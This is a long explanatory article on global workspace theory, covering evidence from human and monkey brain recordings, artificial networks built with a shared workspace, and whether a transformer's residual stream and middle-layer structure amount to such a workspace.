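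Adding prefrontal signals to those from the back of the cortex did not improve decoding. Both theories allow for this result, since workspace neurons are supposed to pass information on rather than add to it.

The timing only partly fitted workspace theory. Category information appeared in the prefrontal cortex for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the image stayed on the screen, which matches a brief ignition. But the theory's supporters also predicted a second ignition when the image disappeared, and none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted combination of responses. The same analysis found that combination at ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second ignition the most serious problem for workspace theory. For integrated information theory, the main problem was the lack of sustained synchrony between visual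 areas.

### The broadcast as a summary

Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some conscious contents, such as abstract concepts and categories. The remaining detail could be lost before it reaches the prefrontal cortex if the link to it is narrow, like the communication subspace between V1 and V2.

Decoders could tell faces from objects even in blocks where neither mattered, which seems to conflict with the simplest version of this idea, that the broadcast contains only what the task requires. Perhaps category is useful even then, because someone looking for a particular letter can dismiss a picture as soon as they know it is a face, without knowing whose face it is or which way it points. Ferrante and colleagues also concede that participants may have kept paying some attention to categories when these were irrelevant.

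The meaning of a word can apparently become conscious without its visual details. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026), people saw a masked word and then heard a word with a related meaning. The spoken word made them better at detecting the masked word and reporting which word it was, but they were unable to say whether it had been in capitals or where on the screen it had appeared. The mask had probably erased those details before the spoken word arrived, so the experiment doesn't show that the workspace usually discards them.

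The Cogitate participants could presumably have said which way a face was pointing if asked. On the summary account, the orientation would have entered the workspace when they were asked, like the cued row in Sperling's experiment. Researchers could test this by showing the same images and making orientation the task. If orientation could then be decoded from the prefrontal cortex, the earlier failure to decode it would be easier to explain by the participants not needing it than by the limits of the electrodes.

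### Detail that the electrodes miss

Supporters of workspace theory reply that the prefrontal cortex contains the detail but that Cogitate's methods were too coarse to find it. Suppose two neighbouring neurons prefer faces turned in opposite directions. When a face turns from one direction to the other, one neuron's rate rises as the other's falls. These changes cancel in the summed activity that an electrode records, so they lie along a null direction for the electrode, but a reader connected to each neuron separately can still tell the orientations apart.

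In the visual cortex, neurons with similar preferences tend to lie close together, so their summed activity still carries information. Dehaene argues that prefrontal neurons with different preferences are mixed together, and that even electrodes inside patients' brains pool the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience* similarly argues that failing to decode fine visual detail in prefrontal areas is not clear evidence against a theory, because many decoding methods rely on an orderly map of the visual field and the prefrontal map is less orderly. Ferrante and colleagues did find statistical support for the absence of orientation information, but only in the signals they measured.

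Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show more detail. Dehaene describes a 2022 experiment in which Joachim Bellet and colleagues used the activity of groups of prefrontal neurons to decode which of 10 to 15 pictures a monkey was seeing. The monkey did not have to report what it saw, and the method worked even when five pictures appeared within half a second. Identifying one of 10 to 15 pictures takes 3.3 to 3.9 bits. At ten pictures per second, perfect decoding would give 33 to 39 bits per second, several times the rate that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour.

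That experiment did not compare pictures the monkeys saw with pictures they missed, so some of the detail may have been unconscious. Other studies have made this comparison using binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and perception switches between them. In 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues used involuntary eye movements to tell whether a monkey was perceiving upward or downward motion, and found prefrontal neurons whose activity switched along with perception, though a choice between two directions is only one bit. Some of the monkey experiments that Dehaene cites provide evidence of detail and others provide evidence of a link to conscious perception, but none provides both.

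Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) review 37 intracranial studies in humans in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*. They agree that recordings in animals have revealed prefrontal activity that fMRI and scalp electrodes miss when subjects don't report what they perceive, but they point out that monkey studies usually involve about two animals, extensively trained with rewards. They note that researchers still disagree about whether the neural correlates of consciousness include the prefrontal cortex.

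### Is the frontal cortex necessary?

Supporters of integrated information theory see no need to propose a hidden code in the prefrontal cortex. The back of the cortex carried information about category, identity and orientation, and the prefrontal cortex added nothing to it. They think a person whose prefrontal cortex stopped working would still experience faces, except for any aspects that prefrontal areas contribute.

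Dehaene replies that visual neurons respond selectively to images even under general anaesthesia, so information at the back of the cortex need not be conscious. The Cogitate experiment could not separate conscious from unconscious activity because it had no unseen images. He also doubts that participants were aware of the orientations, which never mattered to them. This reply makes the theory hard to test. If orientation counts as conscious only when it reaches the workspace, its absence from the prefrontal cortex can always mean that people were unaware of it.

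Studies of brain damage can test whether the prefrontal cortex plays a causal role in conscious access. In 2009 Antoine Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues showed masked digits to 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. The patients needed weaker masking than healthy people to see the digits. Even when both groups named the digits equally well, the patients were less likely to say they had seen them. The damaged area thus contributes to conscious access, but the patients did not lose that access completely, and the left prefrontal cortex is only part of the proposed workspace.

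Dehaene suggests that ignition was missing when an image disappeared because participants had already turned their thoughts elsewhere. The protocol's prediction of ignition applied only if participants consciously noticed the image disappear. Ferrante and colleagues still find its absence surprising, because a blank screen is a clear change in what a person sees.

Dehaene and others from the collaboration then tested his explanation in *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* (2026). People responded to sounds while images appeared and disappeared. If an image occupies the central stage that handles one decision at a time, the response to the sound should be delayed. An image's appearance delayed the response, even when the image was irrelevant to the task. Its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. The delays also rose and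 fell with the prefrontal decoding in the intracranial data.

An image that stays on the screen for 1.5 seconds might therefore occupy the workspace for only a few tenths of a second. A workspace that broadcasts only changes needs less bandwidth, much as video compression saves data by encoding the differences between frames. But the experiment measures how long an image delays a decision, which is the duration of conscious access only if access happens at the decision bottleneck. Opponents of workspace theory would not accept that assumption.

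The consortium's second experiment does include unseen images. Faces and objects appear while people play a difficult video game, and on some trials a signal half a second later prompts them to report whether they saw anything. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for a related comparison of the theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from many single neurons and silence brain areas.

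### Unseen images in the frontal cortex

In *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, Mei and Soto (2025) found that a decoder trained on fMRI responses to seen images could still work on unseen ones. It should have failed if entry into the workspace converted information into a special format. They reanalysed data from seven people, who each judged 1,728 flashed images as animate or inanimate and rated how well they saw them. The images that people said they had not seen were shown for 25 milliseconds on average, and those they said they had seen clearly were shown for 47.

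A decoder trained on one person's conscious trials could distinguish animate from inanimate images on another person's unconscious trials, using activity in visual, parietal or prefrontal cortex. Mei and Soto conclude that the frontal and parietal cortex probably does not serve to broadcast information, and suggest that it instead represents the brain's own perceptual states, as higher-order theories of consciousness propose.

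The evidence for prefrontal cortex is fragile. The brain maps are scaled to show effects of up to 5 points above chance, on a measure where chance is 50 and perfect performance is 100. Three of the seven people judged the images better than chance even when they reported seeing nothing, so they may have been partly aware of the images. In the other four, decoding worked in visual and parietal areas but was not significant in prefrontal cortex. A second method, which compared brain activity with an artificial vision network, still found effects there. The tests also treated the 42 pairings of one person's data with another's as independent, although each person appears in 12 of them, which could make the results look more reliable than they are.

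Workspace theory can accommodate some unconscious information in the frontal lobe. Gaillard and colleagues had predicted that masked words might cause small, brief activity there, and 6 of their 19 frontal electrodes did respond to them. Unconscious and conscious contents could have patterns that point in the same direction, with the unconscious ones too weak or too brief to ignite. A decoder trained on conscious contents would then work on both, as Mei and Soto found. This result counts against a format exclusive to conscious contents, but not against a shared format that can be read once the signal is strong enough. fMRI would have been too slow to detect a difference in duration like the one between 60 and 378 milliseconds in the intracranial recordings.

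## What happens when a narrow workspace is built into a neural network?

The designer of an artificial network can choose how wide the shared channel is, how many modules read it and how contents get in, and can retrain the network after changing any of these. Nobody can widen the workspace of a living brain to see what changes. Researchers built several networks with a built-in workspace from 2021 onwards, years before Anthropic reported a workspace in Claude that nobody had designed. Most of them wanted better performance or less computation, so few varied the width on its own.

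### Modules that compete for slots

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, turned the theory into a component that can be trained along with the rest of a network. Bengio, whose consciousness prior also calls for a small shared state, was a co-author. Their networks consist of specialist modules, each with its own vector. In a transformer, every position in the input counts as a module. In their other designs, the modules are small recurrent networks, which update their vectors step by step. The workspace is a few memory slots, each also a vector.

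At each step, the modules first write to the slots. Every slot has a query, a vector computed from what the slot already holds. Every module has a key, which describes its information, and a value, which carries that information. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores for each slot into positive weights that add up to one. The slot takes in a mixture of the values in these proportions. If three modules score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a stricter version, only the k highest-scoring modules can write. With k = 2, the third module contributes nothing and the other two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

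To read from the workspace, every module, including those that failed to write, instead compares its own query with the slots' keys and adds a weighted mixture of the slots' values to its own vector. The slots keep their contents from one step to the next, so what is already in the workspace affects what can be written to it next.

Sharing information through a workspace takes fewer comparisons than ordinary attention, in which every position is compared with every other. One task used images of 64 × 64 pixels, cut into 256 patches. All-to-all attention takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 comparisons. With a workspace of eight slots, writing takes 256 × 8 = 2,048 comparisons and reading takes another 2,048, for a total of 4,096. Doubling the number of patches would quadruple the comparisons for all-to-all attention but only double them for the workspace.

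The networks with a workspace learned to detect equilateral triangles and answer questions about simple shapes faster than standard transformers did. In transfer tests on 36 pairs of Atari games, a network of ten modules scored a median of 13% higher on the first game and 11% higher on the second when it had a workspace. In a harder test, finding a possibly hidden object at the end of a video, the workspace raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 71.3%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

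Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in a network that predicted the paths of bouncing balls. The separation score measures how well the network kept different balls in different slots, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance.

| Slots | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
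| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

They take the drop at ten slots as support for a channel of limited bandwidth. This drop is the clearest case of a wider workspace doing worse, but going from eight slots to ten is a small change to cause such a large drop. The result may have more to do with how many slots suit a scene with a few balls, or how training happened to go with ten, than with any general limit. Because the comparison concerns the number of items, it also doesn't show whether each slot's vector could have been longer or shorter.

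### One format for separately trained networks

Goyal and colleagues trained all their modules together, so the modules could learn a shared format. In 2021 Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed a workspace for networks that have already been trained. A vision network and a language network may both represent a cat as a vector, but in unrelated formats. In their design, called a global latent workspace, each network gets one translator that converts its vectors into a shared format and another that converts vectors from the shared format into its own. Ten networks would need 20 translators, compared with 90 for translating directly between every pair in both directions.

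Training translators normally requires matched examples, such as photographs with correct captions, which are scarcer than photographs or text alone. Benjamin Devillers, Léopold Maytié and VanRullen reduced this need with cycle consistency, in work first released in 2023. They converted an image vector into the workspace format, then into a text vector, then back through the workspace into an image vector, and trained the translators to reproduce the original vector, which requires no caption. Some matched examples are still necessary, because translators could pass this test while turning every cat into the word "dog" and every "dog" back into a cat.

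With this training, the system needed four to seven times fewer matched examples than one trained only on matched pairs. The vision and language networks both read from its workspace, which was a single vector. The system performed worse when the team removed either the shared workspace or the cycle training. They tested a common format and a way to learn it, so the reduced need for matched examples is weak evidence about how small the vector has to be.

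In 2024 Maytié and colleagues used the same kind of workspace to control a simulated agent. After training on lists of an object's attributes, the agent could do the task from images without further training, and it could also switch from images to attributes. A representation trained only to place matching images and attributes close together, and not to translate back into either, did not allow this transfer. The workspace format therefore has to preserve enough information for each module that reads it to recover its own version of the content.

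In *Learning to chain operations by routing information through a global workspace* (2025), Hugo Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen used a workspace to carry out several operations in a row. Their network adds two numbers, although none of its modules can add. One module takes in the numbers, another increases a number by one, and a third gives the answer. A controller learns which module should use the workspace at each step, so the network can compute 3 + 4 by sending 3 through the increment module four times. With fewer parameters than conventional recurrent networks and transformers, it did better than they did on sums left out of training.

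In the simplest version, each digit activates one of ten units, so sending a digit takes about 3.3 bits. A narrow channel is enough here because the network works in many small steps. Larger additions take longer because they need more steps.

### Five hundred vectors or a single chunk

The Perceiver, which Andrew Jaegle and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, has a much larger shared store. Its main version for classifying photographs has 512 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. These vectors draw information from 50,176 pixels by attention and then exchange it among themselves. Reading the pixels takes about 26 million comparisons, compared with 2.5 billion if every pixel attended to every other.

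In 2022 Arthur Juliani, Kanai and Shuntaro Sasai argued that the Perceiver is a functional global workspace. Its 512 vectors are a bottleneck in the number of elements, but together they contain 524,288 numbers, more than the photograph's 150,528 colour values. The Perceiver therefore saves computation without necessarily discarding information. It also lacks part of the broadcast. Goyal and colleagues point out that its central vectors read from the input repeatedly, but that the design does not maintain specialist modules with their own states. Later processing stages read the central vectors, but nothing goes back to the sources.

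The Conscious Turing Machine of Lenore and Manuel Blum, published in its main form in 2022, has the narrowest workspace and broadcasts to the most processors. It is a mathematical model, so it has no benchmark scores. More than ten million processors each submit a chunk, a short message with a number indicating its importance. The chunks compete in pairs in a knockout tournament with about 24 rounds. The winning chunk enters a short-term memory that holds only one chunk, and the machine then broadcasts that chunk to every processor.

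A chunk wins each contest with a probability proportional to the importance it carries. Suppose four chunks have importance 3, 1, 2 and 2. The first beats the second with probability 3/4 and carries their combined importance of 4 into the next round. Its opponent there also carries 2 + 2 = 4, so the first chunk wins with probability 1/2. Its overall chance is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is its share of the total importance. A chunk's place in the tournament therefore doesn't affect its chance of winning.

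The Blums build a one-chunk limit into their model, so it cannot show that a limit of one is better than five. It does show that selection and broadcast can work with very many processors and no central executive. The tournament needs only local comparisons, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of processors.

### Workspaces for pretrained models

More recent work has added shared channels to pretrained models. *MANAR* (Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits, 2026) replaces the attention layers of transformers that process a whole input at once. Each new layer retrieves a fixed number of vectors from a learned memory of concepts and mixes information from every token into them. The layer then updates each token using these vectors, but also directly from neighbouring tokens, so some information bypasses the workspace.

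On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a standard transformer averaged 83.4. A version with 64 workspace vectors per attention head for a text of 512 tokens scored 83.8. It scored 85.1 with a larger memory and 128 workspace vectors in every third layer. The team also copied the pretrained transformer's attention weights into the new design. After brief further training, this model scored 83.5, so the narrower route had not reduced its performance on these tests.

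The savings grow with the length of the input. At 256 tokens a new layer took about as long as an ordinary one, but at 4,096 tokens it was 14.8 times faster and used 9.3 times less memory. Varying the workspace from 16 to 512 vectors barely changed these savings, probably because each token also read a window of neighbours half as long as the text. At 4,096 tokens that window holds about 2,000 neighbours, so even 512 workspace vectors add little by comparison.

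When Jahshan and colleagues shrank each token's window of neighbours in tests on images, widening the workspace recovered much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy also rose steadily with the size of the memory and had not levelled off at the largest size they tried. One would expect this if the workspace was carrying information that tokens could no longer get directly.

The Global Key-Value Workspace, which Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues presented as a conference poster in 2026, adds a workspace to pretrained language models that generate text. Each layer of such a model has a key-value cache, which stores a key and a value for each earlier token so that later tokens can read them by attention. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) write that the system selects components of the cache, writes them to the workspace and broadcasts the result back to all components. They report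 that this improved reasoning, and that selecting fewer components preserved much of the performance of full broadcast with fewer computing resources. They don't state the size of either effect. Wang is an author of both works.

If a smaller selection keeps much of the performance, the models don't require a full broadcast, but the smaller selection's only advantage is that it needs less computation. With the bouncing balls, by contrast, ten slots gave worse predictions than five.

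*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares three authors with the poster, describes a related system but presents it as a form of memory consolidation, not as a workspace. Each time a language model finishes a line of reasoning, a small added network rewrites parts of the cache. It takes the entries for the latest line and the k earlier entries that received the most attention from that line. All of these entries can influence one another before the network writes the new versions back.

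The researchers froze a fine-tuned language model and trained only the added network. The largest gain was on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where a 1-billion-parameter model went from 38.0% to 44.6%. A 3-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.3% on school mathematics. Results were weaker on Chinese examination questions, which the training had not covered.

The added network also increases the number of parameters and the amount of computation. To control for the extra training, the team compared it with further fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data. The rewriting network usually did better on four of the seven benchmarks, while ordinary fine-tuning tended to do better on the harder MATH problems.

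They also varied k from 16 to 256. No benchmark score changed by more than two points, and most showed no clear trend, although MATH scores were slightly higher with more entries. The name "bottlenecked" refers to an information-theoretic argument that a model reasons better if its memory drops details of the past that don't help predict what comes next. But Oomerjee and colleagues did not measure how much information the rewritten cache retained, and they did not shrink its vectors. Their results are better evidence for reworking the shared contents than for narrowing them.

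### Do the modules use what they receive?

A network can have a workspace and perform well without using it as the theory describes. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model to test this. It has four modules, two of which hold facts. One stores who has each object and the other stores where each person is, so neither is enough to answer "Where is the football?" alone. In every round, the modules put messages into the workspace, and all four receive the same weighted mixture of those messages.

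The model answered 98% of such questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points when the researchers switched the workspace off. This shows that information passes through the workspace, but not what that information is. The first module might send "Jeff", leaving the second to look up where Jeff is, or it might send the finished answer for the second to pass on.

To tell these apart, He and Wu transplanted a message from one situation into another. In the situation that receives the message, Bill is in the hospital and Jeff is in the room with the football. In the situation the message comes from, Bill has the football in the kitchen. If the message has no effect on the receiving module, the answer will still be "room". If the message contains a finished answer, it will be "kitchen". If the message means "Bill" and the module looks him up in its own memory, the answer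 will be "hospital".

The model gave the third kind of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 tests, compared with 0.4% without a transplant. When the researchers left the transplanted message in place but restored the receiver's original memory queries, the original answer came back in all but one case, so the broadcast had worked by changing what the receiver looked up.

A message of this kind can be very short. Naming one of four people takes 2 bits, however much the receiver knows about that person. In a variant with three receivers, which knew people's locations, colours and access rights, all three gave the answer that fitted their own knowledge in 84% of 1,024 tests after receiving the same transplanted message. A narrow broadcast can therefore give many receivers access to rich detail if that detail is already in their memories, but it could not convey an unfamiliar face this way.

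Other models in the study used their workspaces differently. In one design, a single module could read every fact, and the output could draw on the workspace directly. That model answered all its test questions correctly, and it still got 2,017 of 2,048 right when its modules received nothing from the workspace. Two further models shared an architecture but had different training data. One learned to send finished answers, and the other to combine messages with local knowledge. Earlier reports of better scores with a workspace therefore don't establish that the modules were cooperating as the theory proposes.

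### Narrowness, common format or competition?

The systems differ too much to compare their scores directly, but their widths and readers give some idea of what each could show.

| System | Width | Readers | Evidence on width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 2 to 10 slots for the bouncing balls | all modules | best with 5, much worse with 10 |
| Devillers and colleagues | one vector | 2 networks | tests concern matched data and training |
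| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | one digit at a time in the simplest version | 3 modules | tests concern new sums |
| Perceiver | 512 vectors | later processing stages | width is a design setting |
| Conscious Turing Machine | one chunk | over 10 million processors | none, limit set by definition |
| Jahshan and colleagues | 32 to 128 vectors per head in the main tests | all tokens | wider helps when tokens see few neighbours |
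| Global Key-Value Workspace | selected parts of the cache | all parts of the cache | narrower is cheaper and keeps much of the performance |
| He and Wu | one mixed message per round | 4 modules | capacity limits left for later tests |

Narrowness clearly accounts for the savings in computation, but it is much less clear that it makes networks more accurate. In Goyal and colleagues' video test, a Set Transformer, which also sends information through a small set of vectors, scored 65.3%, well below ordinary attention at 70.8% and their own workspace at 71.3%. Unlike the Set Transformer, the workspace keeps its contents from layer to layer and uses them to select what enters next, which may matter more than its size. The main evidence that extra width does harm is still the bouncing-balls experiment.

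The evidence for a common format is stronger. It let Devillers and colleagues train translators with less matched data, and let an agent trained on one kind of input act on another. But modules can cooperate without a single format for the whole system. When He and Wu replaced the broadcast with separate messages between pairs of modules, receivers still combined the messages with their own information. The advantage of a common format is that a new module can join or replace another without a separate translator for each partner.

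Competition seems to have contributed least. On the video test, letting only five positions write gave 71.1%, about the same as letting all of them write in proportion to their scores. He and Wu gave every module's message the same fixed weight, and receivers still used the content as before. But their system had only four modules, and only two held any facts. If ten million processors all wrote with equal weight, each would supply one ten-millionth of the mixture, and a receiver would be unlikely to pick out the message it needed.

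## Is a transformer's residual stream already a global workspace?

Goyal, VanRullen and their colleagues added workspaces to networks, but an ordinary transformer already has a channel that all its layers share. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

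A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of input weights, and writes to it by multiplying its results by output weights. Multiplying the output weights of layer 10 by the input weights of layer 40 gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which show how strongly layer 40 responds to what layer 10 writes. If the product is zero, layer 40 receives nothing directly from layer 10. Layers can therefore use the stream to send information to only some later layers as well as to broadcast it, much as V1 can change its activity along directions that do not affect V2.

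The residual stream is limited as a shared channel because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and each token position has its own stream.

### Four workspace indicators

In 2023 the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, with a large group of colleagues, turned scientific theories of consciousness into indicators that researchers can look for in an AI system. Four of them come from workspace theory:

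- specialised modules that can work in parallel
- a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and makes selection necessary
- global broadcast, so that all the modules receive what is in the workspace
- attention that depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can call on one module after another to carry out a complex task.

The group considered whether the residual stream could count as the workspace. One reason to think so is that the stream is narrower than the layers that use it, since a feedforward layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. But they doubted that this makes it a bottleneck, because the stream is as wide as the input to the whole system. It is also as wide as any layer's output. In a model with a 4,096-wide stream, a feedforward layer's 16,384 neurons jointly produce one vector of 4,096 numbers, which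 is simply added to the stream. In the stricter version of Goyal and colleagues' workspace, by contrast, most modules do not write to the workspace at each step.

They thought the lack of feedback was a more basic problem. If each module belongs to a single layer, earlier modules never receive what later ones write, so the broadcast is not global. If a module extends over many layers, the stream is part of the module and cannot also be a separate workspace. They concluded that the case for transformers having any of the four indicators was relatively weak. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a later journal article by the group, presents such indicators as evidence that can inform estimates of how likely a system is to be conscious.

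Having few dimensions is only one way a workspace's capacity can be limited. Butlin and colleagues point out that a network's capacity is also limited if its activity always settles into one of a restricted set of stable patterns, called attractors. A workspace with 4,096 dimensions and a million equally likely attractors would hold only about 20 bits once it settled.

Some philosophers doubt that a workspace needs limited capacity. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) accepts that standard language models don't seem to have a global workspace, and counts this among the strongest reasons to doubt that they are conscious. But he suggests that brains need a selective workspace because too much information would overload them, whereas a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without one. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*,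 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) imagine removing the limit on a conscious system's working memory. They judge that the system would still be conscious, and conclude that Butlin and colleagues should not require limited capacity. Both arguments are about what consciousness requires, so they don't settle whether a system without a limit would still select and broadcast contents as workspace theory describes.

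Since 2023, researchers have found more organisation inside trained models than the architecture alone would suggest. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) still find no competition for a limited resource in the transformer's design. However, they cite the J-space and the synergistic core, a pattern of interaction between attention heads, as evidence that we can't infer how a trained model works from its feedforward design alone.

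### How a wide stream gets crowded

A model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 dimensions might have, in each layer, 32 attention heads that produce 128 numbers each and a feedforward layer of 16,384 neurons. By the middle of the model, 16 layers with a total of 262,144 neurons and 65,536 head outputs have written to the stream. That is 80 times as many numbers as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar 50-layer model, in which the neurons alone outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1 at the halfway point. They infer that the stream's bandwidth must be in very high demand and that the layers communicate in superposition.

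By the threshold formula for simple readers, a stream of this width has room for about 44 active features out of 100,000. Unlike a workspace with five slots, which cannot hold a sixth item, the stream can carry more features than this, even hundreds more, but each added feature makes every reading a little less reliable.

Features in the stream also compete mildly, because transformers usually rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. If 25 perpendicular features of equal strength are active, each is one fifth as long as the whole vector, and with 100 active, each is one tenth as long. A layer that writes a very large vector therefore weakens everything else that later layers read, without removing any of it.

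Some components may free up space in the residual stream by deleting information. Elhage and colleagues found feedforward neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so each neuron detects a pattern and subtracts it from the stream. Some attention heads that attend mainly to the current token seem to do the same. The researchers describe these as hints of "memory management", and note that such components might delete information only in certain situations.

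### The narrower link between positions

Information moves from one position's stream to another's only through attention heads, and each head is much narrower than the stream. In the example model, a head's value matrix first converts the 4,096 numbers at each earlier position into 128, which discards 3,968 of the stream's dimensions. The head then takes a weighted average of these short vectors, and its output matrix converts the result back into a vector of 4,096 numbers that always lies in the same 128-dimensional subspace.

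At 16 bits per number, a head can move at most 2,048 bits from one position to another at a time, while the whole vector takes 65,536 bits to store. To be useful, a head has to specialise. If its matrices line up with 128 perpendicular features, it can move all of them without interference and leave out the rest. A random sample of the stream would be too noisy. Projecting 25 active features onto 128 random dimensions raises a simple reader's typical error from 0.08 to 0.43, which is too large for a threshold of one half.

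Averaging brings back the binding problem. If an attention head gives equal weight to a position with the feature for "red" and another with the feature for "car", the result contains both features at half strength, with no information about which position each came from.

The limit applies to each head separately. Together, the 32 heads in one layer have 32 × 128 = 4,096 dimensions, so they could copy an entire vector if they all attended to the same position. A layer can copy less in models whose heads share value matrices. In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each matrix, so a layer can take at most 1,024 dimensions from any one position.

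Positions compete within each attention head, because the head's weights add up to one and more weight on one position leaves less for the others. But the competition is separate in each head, so 32 heads can favor 32 different positions, whereas in workspace theory the same winner reaches all the readers. Chandaria and colleagues add that a transformer computes the weights in parallel in a single pass, with no bottleneck that forces a selection. The links between positions therefore resemble the communication subspaces between brain areas more than a single broadcast.

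### A peak or a valley in the middle layers

A stream of 4,096 dimensions could carry activity that uses only a few of them. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured how many dimensions the activity uses in five models, each with 32 layers and a stream of that width. They gave the models 20-token passages, recorded the vector at the last token and compared 10,000 passages at a time.

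They estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which neighbouring points spread out, from the distances between neighbours. The number of neighbours grows faster with distance when the dimension is higher. If the points are evenly spread, a circle in a plane needs a radius 1.41 times as large to contain twice as many, but a ball in ten dimensions needs one only 1.07 times as large. The method works even if the points lie on a curved surface.

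The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, far below 4,096. Its peak began around layer 6 or 7 in most of the models and was largely over by layer 20. Untrained models had no peak, and the dimension stayed low when the words were in random order. In the peak layers, simple classifiers could no longer recover surface details such as passage length, but they were near their best at judging grammar and meaning. Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better, though this correlation rests on 15 combinations of five models and three text collections.

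Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found nearly the opposite shape. They took all the token vectors from a single prompt and calculated how evenly the variation was spread over different directions. If pᵢ is the share that belongs to direction i, their measure is the entropy

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

which is low when a few directions dominate. Another version of their formula gives the logarithm of the participation ratio, except that they do not subtract the average vector first.

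In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. The dip deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models. It was weak in BERT, which uses the text on both sides of each word, and in Mamba, which processes sequences without attention. An image model that predicts one patch after another also had a dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to training models to predict the next element in a sequence. Since vectors from the middle layers did better than those from the last layer on most of 32 language tasks, they suggest that the model is discarding noise and keeping useful information.

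*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) instead attributes the valley to the size of a single vector. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the valley appeared when the first token's vector became extremely large in the middle layers. The paper proves that such a vector must lower the entropy. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Their participation ratio, computed without subtracting the average, is 20. If the first vector becomes 100 times as long, the ratio falls to about 1.004, although the other 19 still point in different directions. The valley is therefore weak evidence that the model has compressed the meaning of the text.

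*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also questions the link between compression and quality. It found the same fall and rise in entropy, but the vectors clearly separated texts by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

### Why the measures disagree

The peak and the valley can occur in the same layers because they describe different sets of vectors. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many passages, which leaves out the oversized first token, while Skean and colleagues compared the tokens within one prompt. Even without the first token, the two measurements could differ. If every token in a recipe moves towards a direction for cooking and every token in a contract moves towards one for law, the vectors within each text become more alike while the vectors across texts stay varied.

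The formulas also define dimension differently. A single quantity, such as an angle, could move the stream along a closed curve that winds through 50 dimensions. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. Its participation ratio can be as high as 50, if the curve extends equally in all 50 directions. A code with an intrinsic dimension of about ten could therefore still use most of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

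| Source | What it compares | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | last tokens of 10,000 passages | peak in the early to middle layers |
| Skean and colleagues | all tokens in one prompt | valley in the middle layers |

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a third pattern, found by training small networks to convert the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B into binary codes and estimating the entropy of these codes over 262,144 texts. The entropy was higher in deeper layers. Within each layer, it rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off. The paper takes this plateau as evidence that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and that excess information is lost or distorted. But a position doesn't need to store all the preceding text, because later layers can still read earlier positions through attention.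 The plateau may therefore partly reflect how much of that text the model needs at that point.

### The synergistic core

Researchers have also studied how the components that share the stream interact. Two sources are redundant if they provide the same information, and synergistic if together they provide information that neither provides alone. XOR is the standard example of synergy, because one random input reveals nothing about the output but both together determine it.

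Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded how strongly each attention head wrote to the stream while a model generated 100 tokens. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much of the information the pair carried forward in time was synergistic and how much was redundant. They ranked the heads on both measures and subtracted one rank from the other. In several model families, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers and the most redundant ones were near the input and output. This pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

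The synergistic heads also mattered more to performance. Adding noise to the top quarter of them lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to the same number of random or redundant heads. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning worked better when it changed only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it changed a random half or the more redundant half. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions showed no such difference.

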